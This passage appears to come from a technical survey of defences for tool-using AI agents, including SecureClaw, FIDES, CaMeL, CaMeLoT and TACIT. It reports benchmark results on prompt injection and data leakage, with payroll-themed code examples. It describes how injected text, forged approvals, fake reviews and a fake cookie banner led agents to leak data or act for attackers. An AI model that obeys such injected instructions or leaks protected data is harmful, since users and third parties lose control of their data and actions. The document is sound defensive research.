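*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent's actions rather than secrecy. It has ten settings and over 400 tools, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools. Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on 2,000 cases that place the attack in the user's own prompt. No attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 88.9% of the tasks. No attacks succeeded on four other models either, including the newer GPT-5.6-Luna. Ma and Schmid also tested three of these four models without a defence, and between 49.8% and 85.4% of the attacks succeeded.

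These zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the attacks in AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench as weak, and reports that a pair of simple filters, one on tool inputs and one on tool outputs, stopped all of them. The 25 direct attacks on the executor are a harder test of SecureClaw's control over actions.

The 93.95% baseline for secrecy reflects the choice of model. In the original *AgentLeak* study, messages between agents leaked in 75.3% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents usually took care with passwords and keys. They still disclosed other sensitive data when a user pressed them or the situation was less clear-cut, and they sometimes included data in messages and tool calls even after recognising that it was sensitive. A current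 model without protection would probably leak less than GPT-4o mini did, so SecureClaw would have less to prevent. Ma and Schmid tried only one other model on AgentLeak, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no leaks in 50 cases.

### Removing each protection

SecureClaw combines handles with approval of actions, so Ma and Schmid switched each off in turn to find out which prevents leaks. They tested each version on 24 attacked and 24 ordinary AgentLeak cases.

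| Version | Leaks between agents (attacked cases) | Leaks in shared memory (attacked cases) | Leaks in ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both protections | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Handles only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Approval only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Neither | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

The handles account for the difference. The two versions with handles had no leaks, while the two without them leaked between agents in 11 of 48 attacked runs. The sample is too small for precise rates, and the one-case difference in shared memory means little.

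Handles don't control actions, however. In a separate payment test, Ma and Schmid raised an amount from $100 to $10,000, redirected a payment, forged an approval and replayed an old payment. The executor blocked all four attempts, but all four succeeded when the researchers switched off its checks.

### Permitted mistakes and missed fields

The four attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo stayed within the policy. In three, the policy allowed the type of action but did not restrict it tightly enough to the right person or context, so the attacker could choose the target. In the fourth, the agent made a permitted change to the wrong object. The executor guarantees that an action matches its approval, but a policy that allows the agent to email any supplier also allows it to send vendor A's invoice to vendor B.

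On AgentLeak, 15 of the 16 remaining leaks were in the final answer, which the policy allows the agent to give. SecureClaw can require the user to confirm an answer before releasing it. In these tests, software confirmed automatically in place of a user, and Ma and Schmid did not measure how much the agent's success depended on the automatic confirmation.

The handles also protect only what the gateway recognises as sensitive. Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss protected fields at random. When it missed 1% of them, a protected value appeared in an answer, message or shared memory in 3.63% of attacked cases, rising to 13.10% when it missed 10%. An automatic detector that read field names and privacy instructions, but not the values, found 99.22% of the protected fields. Because each task has many fields, it still missed at least one protected field in 117 of 996 tasks.

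The gateway did little damage when it wrongly hid up to 20% of the harmless fields, as the agent still completed about 82% of its tasks. A more cautious version, which used only the structure of the records to decide what to hide, leaked no protected values in the 996 scenarios and completed 85.9% of the tasks. But AgentLeak's records are divided into named fields, while a contract or a letter gives the gateway much less structure to work with.

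## What happens when a task depends on what the data says?

SecureClaw summarises documents by the same rules whatever the task. An agent often needs less than a summary, perhaps a single fact that determines its next step. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a planner that can ask for such facts. It keeps restricted tool results in labelled variables and lets the agent ask a second model about their contents.

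### Which tasks need the data

Whether an agent needs to see any data depends on the task. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data are d. Each sequence consists of tool calls and a final reply to the user. The task is data independent if

at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d,

and data dependent otherwise. Sending out payslips meets this condition if the agent refers to each payslip by a variable's name, which doesn't depend on the contents.

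Some tasks are data independent even though a model has to read the data. For example, to send each employee a plain-language explanation of their payslip, the agent can fetch the payslip, have a second model explain it, and email the explanation, all without reading either text. Listing underpaid employees is also data independent if the second model writes the list and the agent passes it on unread.

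Now suppose the agent must file a separate correction request for each underpaid employee. It should file one request if only Ana is underpaid, and two if Ben is too. No fixed sequence of steps works in both cases, so the task is data dependent, and the planner has to learn something about the salaries. The same task would be data independent if the payroll system had a tool that accepted a whole list of names, because the agent could then pass it a hidden list.

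### Hiding results in variables

The simplest design that Costa and colleagues describe is the variable-passing planner. It stores every tool result in its own memory and gives the model only a new variable name. When the model uses that name in a later call, the planner substitutes the stored value. The model can't read the variables' contents, so this planner can complete only data-independent tasks, whose steps don't depend on what the data says.

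FIDES is more selective. It hides a result only if adding it to the context would make the context's label more restrictive. Sending Ana's salary to her would work like this:

1. The context contains only the user's request, which is trusted and which anyone may read.
2. The model calls `get_payslip("Ana")`. The result has two fields: the month, which anyone may read, and the salary, which only Ana and Payroll may read.
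3. FIDES compares the label of each field with the context's label. It adds the month to the context. It stores the salary in memory along with its label, and the model sees only the name `#payslip_0.salary`.
4. The model asks to email `#payslip_0.salary` to Ana.
5. FIDES looks up the variable and attaches its label, {Ana, Payroll}, to that argument of the call.
6. A policy check compares the label with the list of recipients. Ana is a permitted reader, so the email goes out.

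The context's label hasn't changed, so the agent can do the same for Ben. A call's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so even the confirmation that Ana's email went out carries the salary's label, and FIDES hides it too. Tools can avoid some of this hiding by labelling each field of their results separately.

Because each argument has its own label, the policy can apply different rules to each one. For example, it could require that only trusted data influenced the choice of recipient, while allowing the message to include text from the web.

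Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. One allows an action with consequences only if trusted data alone led to it. The other allows data to go only to their permitted readers. A strict policy requires both. A more permissive policy also lets the agent send data to other people if the context is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended it. This form of declassification would let the user send the list of underpaid employees to a labour inspector without changing any labels, but it would also let through an honest mistake, such as attaching Ben's payslip to Ana's email. Costa and colleagues used the permissive policy for emails and chat messages in their tests.

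### The quarantined model

The idea of a second model comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and calls tools, while the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs both models and holds the variables.

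If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. It sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the user the summary without passing its text to the privileged model.

Willison would let the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only if it had to come from a fixed set of categories, so that software could verify it before passing it on. He called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model's text could also trick the user into copying private data to an attacker's website.

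In FIDES, the planner calls the quarantined model through a tool named `query_llm`, supplying a question, the variables to read and the format of the answer. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels on all the query's inputs. An explanation of Ana's payslip is therefore as restricted as the payslip. Text in the variables can still mislead the quarantined model, for instance with an instruction to produce an empty summary, but the model can't call tools.

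When the planner has to see a value to choose its next step, it uses another tool, `inspect`, which puts the value into the context. The context then takes on the value's label, which may prevent the agent from making calls it needs later.

### Answers of a fixed type

FIDES reduces this cost by restricting what the quarantined model can answer. For the correction requests, the agent could make these calls:

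```
get_payslip("Ana")                       -> #payslip_0
query_llm("Is the salary below 2,000?",
          #payslip_0, output=bool)       -> #answer_0
inspect(#answer_0)                       -> true
file_correction("Ana", #payslip_0)
```

The type `bool` permits only true or false. Constrained decoding enforces this type by blocking any output outside a given format as the model generates its answer. The answer shows the planner whether Ana earns less than 2,000 but not how much she earns.

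FIDES then adds the type to the label, so the answer's label is ({Ana, Payroll}, bool). Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

An `enum` is a choice from a fixed list, and a `string` is free text. Types combine like other labels, so a yes-or-no answer about Ana joined with free text about Ben has the label ({Payroll}, string).

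Suppose the agent has inspected a yes-or-no answer for both Ana and Ben, then tries to email Ana that it has filed her correction. Under the strict rule for readers, the context's label is {Payroll}, so the policy blocks the email. With types in the labels, the policy can make an exception for contexts that contain only yes-or-no answers about secrets. Whoever writes that policy accepts that the email might reveal whether Ben is underpaid, but it can't reveal his salary. This form of declassification limits how much each answer can reveal, but it doesn't limit the total, because two joined `bool` answers still have the type `bool`.

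### What the proof covers

The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove is explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying of secrets. They also express it in terms of what an observer knows. Let d₀ be the real stored data and g the effect of the agent's actions. An observer who sees only public data can't rule out any data store in the set

K(g) = all d such that d and d₀ have the same public data, and g(d) and g(d₀) do too.

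Explicit secrecy requires that the agent's actions not shrink the set of values an outsider considers possible. If an outsider thought Ana's salary could be anything from 1,500 to 3,000, the public effects of the actions must not let them rule out any of those amounts.

Implicit flows remain possible, and they are hard to avoid when a task depends on the data. Suppose an agent must file a correction request only if Ana is underpaid. Outsiders who can see that the request was filed learn that she is underpaid. No planner could complete this task and satisfy noninterference. Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as too restrictive.

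The proof treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing and the size of network messages. It also can't cover information that a policy releases on purpose, such as anything that passes through an exception for yes-or-no answers or trusted contexts.

### Results on AgentDojo

To evaluate FIDES, Costa and colleagues first sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by the information the planner needs. The table shows the percentage of each suite's tasks in each category.

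| Suite | Data independent | Data independent, with a quarantined model | Data dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 18.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 19.0 | 38.1 | 42.9 |

Only about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks are data dependent. In the rest, the planner could in principle work without reading any untrusted data. The share could be quite different in real offices, because these are short tasks that researchers wrote for a benchmark.

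Costa and colleagues then attacked the agents with injected text that used the names of the available tools. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner, which puts every result into the context, and 21 succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could still open untrusted variables and follow instructions it found in them. With policy checks, no injections succeeded against either planner.

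These counts come from a manual review, which excluded cases that AgentDojo had misclassified or that the policies allowed as harmless. The review also excluded attacks that changed only the agent's words, which FIDES doesn't try to stop. One such attack made the agent describe a place as "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit".

The policy checks prevented the attacks, and the variables affected how much work the agent could still do. The next table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

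| Model and planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic, no policies | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic, with policies | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

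With policies on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner in every suite except travel. Its lead across the suites averaged 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. The basic planner did better on travel because the policies allow many of the travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted data.

Security still reduced the share of tasks completed. With o1, the average fell from about 84% for the basic planner without policies to about 61% for FIDES with them. Some of the lost tasks were ones the policies should block, such as banking tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file. Others failed because the model made mistakes. GPT-4o confused variable names, for example, and in one Slack task it fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made the context untrusted.

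AgentDojo also counts lucky guesses as successes. A planner that can only pass variables along should not be able to complete any of the travel tasks, but with GPT-4o such a planner completed 43% of them, in some cases by recommending the right hotel without seeing any ratings or reviews. With o1 it completed only 2%. The GPT-4o scores for FIDES may therefore include some lucky guesses.

### Why the results say little about secrecy

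FIDES can hide confidential data in variables, but in Costa and colleagues' evaluation it created variables only for untrusted data. Confidential data from a trusted source went into the context, and the policies alone had to stop the agent from sending it to the wrong people. Ana's payslip would come from the company's own payroll database, so the version they tested would have shown the planner her salary.

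Hiding confidential data too would probably make the agent's work harder, because the planner would have to track more variables and use the quarantined model more often. GPT-4o already had trouble with both. The evaluation doesn't measure how many more tasks the agent would fail.

Costa and colleagues also left constrained decoding, the idea that would help most with data-dependent tasks, out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. The planner could ask the quarantined model for a yes or no, but nothing forced the answer into that form, and the label didn't record a type. Opening a one-word answer therefore restricted the context as much as opening the whole text.

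Microsoft has since released an experimental version of FIDES to developers in its Agent Framework, but this version automatically hides only untrusted results. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* lists variables for confidential data and constrained answers among its future directions.

### Testing typed answers

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested typed answers in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and can pass the privileged agent only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. It can also store free text in variables that the privileged agent can't read. They built three agents, each with and without this protection.

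| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. These were enough to choose a product. The bug-fixing agent received a category of bug and the places in the code to look at, and it succeeded about a third less often. Bug reports often explain in words what the program ought to do, and a list of line numbers doesn't include that explanation.

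For the scheduling test, Jacob and colleagues created calendars for 200 simulated people and put a marker phrase in every event description to detect leaks. The attacker, posing as the other person in an email exchange, asked for the user's calendar data. The unprotected agent sent the marker in 63% of the exchanges. In the protected version, the quarantined agent read the emails and passed on only a list of suggested time slots, so the attacker's request never reached the agent that could see the calendar.

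The typed answers kept the attacker's instructions away from that agent, but it still read the user's private events. Hiding secrets requires different types. Jacob and colleagues count an integer as safe because it can't contain an instruction, but a salary is an integer. Protecting Ana's salary would mean giving the planner less information, such as a yes or no or a broad pay band.

Typed answers can also be false. A seller could post fake reviews to raise a product's scores, and the protected agent couldn't detect them. Jacob and colleagues add that the right fields for each task can be hard to find, and that the bug-fixing agent took considerable trial and error.

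*MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of protections for groups of agents, includes a version of FIDES that shows the planner only yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. It replaces longer results with references until the system delivers the results to an authorised recipient. Like the original evaluation, this version hides data because they are untrusted, whether or not they are secret.

### Asking the user less often

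*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the FIDES researchers, argues that judging FIDES by task completion alone undervalues it. Many agents ask the user to approve every action with consequences. The paper points out that earlier studies compared protected agents that never asked for approval with unprotected agents that would need a person watching them. It therefore counts how many tasks an agent completes without approvals, and how many approvals it needs for the tasks it completes.

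Prudentia is a new planner built on top of FIDES. FIDES doesn't give the model the labels and policies, so the model can break a rule it hasn't been given. Prudentia adds them to the model's instructions and has the model write a plan before it opens a variable. It can also ask the user to confirm that a variable's contents are trustworthy. If a trustworthy email contains ten errands, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

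These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, the newest of the four models they tested:

| Planner | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed, all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every action with consequences | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
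| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

When both could ask the user for approval, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the basic planner with a weaker model, but not with a stronger one. Prudentia needed far fewer approvals than either. In tests with two smaller models, o3-mini and o4-mini, Prudentia did better on data-independent tasks by not opening variables it didn't need, and on data-dependent tasks by asking the user about the data instead of about each action. The approval counts assume that the user approves every request in a successful run and stops every attack, which is optimistic for people who see such requests all day.

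Variables and planning also make an agent more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, the average cost per task in the four suites was 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic planner with labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce these costs.

Prudentia's design also puts protection from injected instructions ahead of secrecy. The planner can ask the user to vouch for untrusted data, but it has no matching request to release confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, which the user can judge better when approving a particular action. When Prudentia opens one variable without the user's endorsement, it opens all the others too, because the context is already untrusted and hiding the rest no longer helps the agent avoid approvals. If each variable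 held one employee's salary, a question about Ana's salary could put everyone's into the model's context.

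## Can an agent write a program that tracks secrets as it runs?

When FIDES's planner opens a variable, the contents go into the model's context. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes CaMeL, a system whose planner can't open any variables. The planner receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a complete program for the task before any data arrive. CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a record attached to a value that lists where the value came from and who may read it.

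The model writes in a restricted form of Python, a language that models know well. CaMeL runs the program with its own interpreter, which carries out one instruction at a time, calls the tools and updates the capabilities.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains what this adds to Willison's own design with a privileged and a quarantined model. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but text injected into the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can stop the email or ask the user about it.

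### The payslip task as a program

Suppose a payroll officer asks the agent to send Ana an explanation of her payslip and Ben a copy of his. The model writes the program below but puts the wrong name in the last line. The comments show the capabilities the interpreter would attach.

```
ana_slip = get_payslip("Ana")
# sources: payroll database
# readers: Ana, Payroll

ben_slip = get_payslip("Ben")
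# sources: payroll database
# readers: Ben, Payroll

ana_note = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Explain this payslip in plain words: {ana_slip}", str)
# sources: user, payroll database, quarantined model
# readers: Ana, Payroll

send_email(to="Ana", body=ana_note)    # allowed
send_email(to="Ana", body=ben_slip)    # refused
```

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function that returns either permission or a refusal with a reason. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, quote one that lets an agent change a bank password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A policy for email could follow the same pattern:

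```
def email_policy(to, body):
    if not is_trusted(to):
        return Denied("The recipient does not come from the user.")
    if not may_read(to, body):
        return Denied("The recipient may not read this text.")
    return Allowed()
```

The name "Ana" counts as trusted because the model took it from the user's request. The first email goes out because Ana is allowed to read `ana_note`, but the interpreter blocks the second because she isn't allowed to read `ben_slip`. If the program had taken a recipient from a timesheet's comment field, the policy would have blocked the call at its first test. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL can also prompt the user to confirm a call that breaks a policy.

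The company that hosts the directing model never receives a payslip. The quarantined model does read Ana's payslip, but its job is easier, so a smaller model running on the payroll office's own computer may be good enough. No outside model provider would then see a salary.

Somebody has to write the policies and decide which capabilities each tool attaches to its results. This can take some thought even for simple tools. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the user and everyone invited may read a calendar event, but its description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies.

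### Normal and strict tracking

Because the plan is a program, it can make decisions that the model never learns about. The agent can file correction requests for underpaid employees like this:

```
for name in ["Ana", "Ben"]:
    slip = get_payslip(name)
    if slip.salary < 2000:
        file_correction(name, slip)
```

To do this task, FIDES's planner had to be given a yes or no for each employee. In CaMeL, the interpreter compares the numbers without revealing to the model who is underpaid. Anyone who can see the requests can still find out who is underpaid.

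CaMeL has two ways of tracking such decisions. In normal mode, a value inherits the capabilities of the values that the program used to compute it. That misses implicit flows, like the one in this program:

```
if ana_slip.salary < 2000:
    send_email(to="Inspector", body="Please call the payroll office.")
```

The policy allows the email because anyone may read its fixed text. In strict mode, everything inside the `if` block also inherits the condition's capabilities, so only Ana and Payroll may read the message, and the interpreter refuses to send it to the inspector. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe CaMeL blocking a similar email that would have been sent only if an account balance exceeded a threshold.

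Strict mode also covers errors, according to *PolicySniff*. If a program crashes only for certain salaries, the absence of its later emails reveals something about the salary. Tallam and Miller suggest turning strict mode on automatically for any loop whose number of repetitions depends on a secret. However, strict mode blocks more legitimate work, since the payroll office may have good reason to contact the inspector. It also falls short of noninterference, as Garby and colleagues showed by finding implicit flows that the interpreter misses.

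### What the model learns when a program fails

Models make programming mistakes, so CaMeL lets the model try again after an error. But error messages can contain data. If a program tries to turn the text "2840 gross" into a number, Python's error message quotes the text, so an unedited message would show the model Ana's salary. An injected instruction could reach the model in the same way.

CaMeL censors error messages before the model sees them, which gives the model less information for repairing the program. Garby and colleagues point out that the censoring has no formal guarantee. The retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so each new program starts with no record of the earlier failure that influenced it.

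A retry can also repeat an action. If the program crashes after emailing Ana, the corrected version may email her again. Garby and colleagues avoid this in their own agent, which tests a program on artificial data and runs it for real only once it works.

### Why surprises are difficult

An ordinary agent reads each result before choosing its next step, but CaMeL's planner needs to have the format of every tool's output beforehand, for example whether `get_payslip` returns a number, a list or a page of text. AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit these formats, so researchers who test CaMeL on AgentDojo add them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job.

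Unexpected results cause more trouble. Suppose the payroll service returns a message that Ana's payslip has moved to an archive. An ordinary agent would look in the archive, but CaMeL's program can do so only if the model wrote a branch for that case. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks in their tests came from committing to a plan too early. In some, the program requested data for one period, received data for another, and continued because it had no check for the mismatch.

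They tested groups of agents that each ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of what can go wrong. None of the drop came from refused calls, because they set no security policies.

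Planning ahead is hardest when the data contain the instructions. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and do exactly what it asks. In Garby and colleagues' tests, the model got around this by writing a program with a branch for every tool, which selected a branch based on the file's contents. An attacker who could alter the file could therefore choose the tool, and two attacks succeeded this way while the policies were off.

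### Results on AgentDojo

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, give CaMeL's original completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, without naming the model. Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers had excluded such cases from what the system should prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

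Later tests identify the models used and show where tasks fail. In 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

| Suite | Tasks | Completed | Blocked by a policy | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 28 | 7 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 97 | 49 | 26 | 22 |

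A better model would probably fix many of the 22 failures, but it may not help with the blocked tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two other models. Without policies, GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 attempts and MiMo-v2.5 completed 34. With policies, each completed 18 (37.5%), the same share as Claude Haiku 4.5. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the matching scores suggest that the policies, rather than the choice of model, limited how many banking tasks were completed. In everyday use, CaMeL could ask the user for approval in many of the blocked cases, and some of those tasks would then succeed. Neither test measured how many approvals that would take.

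With the policies on, no injection succeeded in any of Garby and colleagues' completed banking runs. Ma and Schmid also tested CaMeL, adapting its published code to their own setup. None of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

These scores are better evidence about secrecy than the FIDES results, which came from a version that hid only untrusted data. CaMeL's planner reads no tool results, yet an agent with a small current model completed half of AgentDojo's tasks. In many of them, though, the quarantined model had to read the data.

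### Planning for an unseen screen

Some agents look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard instead of calling named tools like `send_email`. They normally check the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, first released in January 2026.

The planner still writes the whole program in advance, so it has to guess what might appear. The program asks a quarantined model that can interpret images to describe the screen. A second quarantined query then compares the description with a prediction and answers true or false, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. In simplified form:

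```
screen = describe_screen()
if verify_hypothesis("A cookie banner is visible", screen):
    click(find("the button that closes the banner"))
```

Programs of this kind averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They used the 109 automatically graded tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. With the protection, the agent completed 31 of them (28.4%) on the first attempt. It completed 62 (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts, hence the paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. To benefit from five attempts, a user would need to know which one had worked, and the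 failed ones could leave unwanted changes on a real computer.

The planner mattered more than the model that looked at the screen. On a set of 60 tasks, agents with three very different screen-reading models had success rates within 3.3 percentage points of one another after five attempts. The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as an unprotected one. A version based on FIDES completed a similar share of the tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it consulted the planner again at every step.

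This version keeps the screen's contents from the planner, and a user could run the screen-reading model locally to keep them from the provider as well. But it leaves out CaMeL's data policies, because a click's coordinates don't show whether it will close a window or send a payslip. As a result, nothing tracks who may read what is on the screen. An attacker also has a new way to mislead the agent. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the agent followed its own plan for closing banners and clicked through to the attacker's site. Neither checking the page's underlying code nor asking a second model reliably stopped the attack.

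### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If the twentieth call breaks a policy, the agent has already made the first nineteen. CaMeLoT, released by Nikolaou and colleagues in September 2026, examines the program before the agent calls any tool.

CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of every order in which its steps could happen. A model checker, a standard tool for verifying hardware and software, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. The rules can concern the order of events, which CaMeL's policies can't easily express because each looks at a single call. A payroll office could require approval before anything goes to a labour inspector:

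AG(send_to_inspector ⇒ approval_given).

Here A means "on every path" and G means "at every step". With F for "eventually", another rule could require the agent to close every correction request it files:

AG(file_correction ⇒ AF close_correction).

If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the path, and the planner rewrites the program. The agent hasn't fetched any data at this stage, so the description can't reveal a salary the way an error message could. The map treats every branch of an `if` statement as possible, whatever the condition, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

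To test rules about the order of actions, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts. In one, the agent cut a computer off from the network without the required approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This result was expected because the researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

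A test on AgentDojo, again with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared CaMeLoT's decisions with CaMeL's, with the rewriting of rejected programs largely switched off. The two systems agreed on 59 of the 75 tasks for which the model had written a suitable program. Of all 97 tasks, 42 succeeded under both systems, compared with 49 under CaMeL alone. An agent that had to pass both checks would therefore complete somewhat fewer tasks, unless rewriting recovered some of the rejected programs.

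For secrecy, CaMeLoT adds little beyond rules about order. It can check in advance whether a recipient's name comes from a trusted source, but who may read a document is often unknown until the agent fetches it, so CaMeLoT leaves that check to CaMeL. CaMeLoT would accept the program that emails Ben's payslip to Ana, and CaMeL would refuse that email only after fetching both payslips and sending Ana her explanation.

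## Can a type checker stop generated code from leaking what it computes on?

CaMeLoT checks the order of a program's steps in advance, but it checks who may read a payslip only when the program runs. TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), which Odersky and colleagues built at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, checks for leaks before the program starts. The agent writes its code in the programming language Scala 3. The compiler, which translates the code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that could reveal a protected value by printing it, sending it or writing it to an ordinary file. Existing agents such as Claude Code can use TACIT like any other tool, by passing it snippets of code.

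### Types, pure functions and capabilities

A type describes what kind of value something is. In Scala, `Int` is a whole number and `String` is text. A function that takes text and returns a whole number has the type `String -> Int`. Before any code runs, the compiler's type checker looks for mismatches, such as dividing a name by two. It examines only the code, so its guarantees hold for whatever data the code later receives.

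In most programming languages, a function's type doesn't show everything the function does. A function that takes a payslip and returns its length could also email the payslip to a stranger. Programmers call a function pure if it computes a result from its input and has no other effect.

To let the compiler recognise pure functions, TACIT ties each kind of outside action to a capability, a program value that grants the right to perform it. (In CaMeL, the word means the record of a value's sources and readers.) For example, code needs a file handle to write to a file. It can't make this handle itself and has to get it from TACIT's library. An extension of the type checker called capture checking then adds the capabilities a function can use to the function's type:

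```
String -> Unit            can use no capabilities
String ->{notes} Unit     can use the file handle "notes"
```

`Unit` means the function returns nothing useful. If a tool accepts only functions of type `String -> Unit`, the compiler rejects any function from the agent that writes to `notes`. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity. The program as a whole can read files and use the network, but chosen parts must be pure.

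### Computing on a salary inside a wrapper

An administrator tells TACIT which folders hold secrets. When the agent's code reads a file from one of them, the library returns the text inside a wrapper called `Classified[String]`. The code can't take the text out, but it can compute on it through a method called `map`:

```scala
def map[B](op: T -> B): Classified[B]
```

`T` is the type of the hidden value, and `B` is the type of the result. The method applies the function `op` to the hidden value and puts the result in a new wrapper. The plain arrow in `T -> B` means `op` must be pure.

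Suppose each payslip file contains just a monthly salary. The compiler accepts this code, which tests whether Ana earns less than 2,000:

```scala
val underpaid = requestFileSystem("/payroll") {
  val slip = readClassified("/payroll/payslips/ana.txt")
  slip.map(text => text.toInt < 2000)
}
println(underpaid)
```

It rejects this code, which tries to copy the salary into an ordinary file:

```scala
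requestFileSystem("/payroll") {
  val slip = readClassified("/payroll/payslips/ana.txt")
  val notes = access("/payroll/notes.txt")
  slip.map(text => notes.write(text))
}
```

The error message, slightly shortened, would be:

```
Found:    (text: String) ->{notes} Unit
Required: String -> Unit
Capability `notes` cannot flow into capture set {}.
```

Printing and network requests need capabilities too, so the compiler also rejects them inside `map`. Code there can't open another file either, because `requestFileSystem` itself needs a capability.

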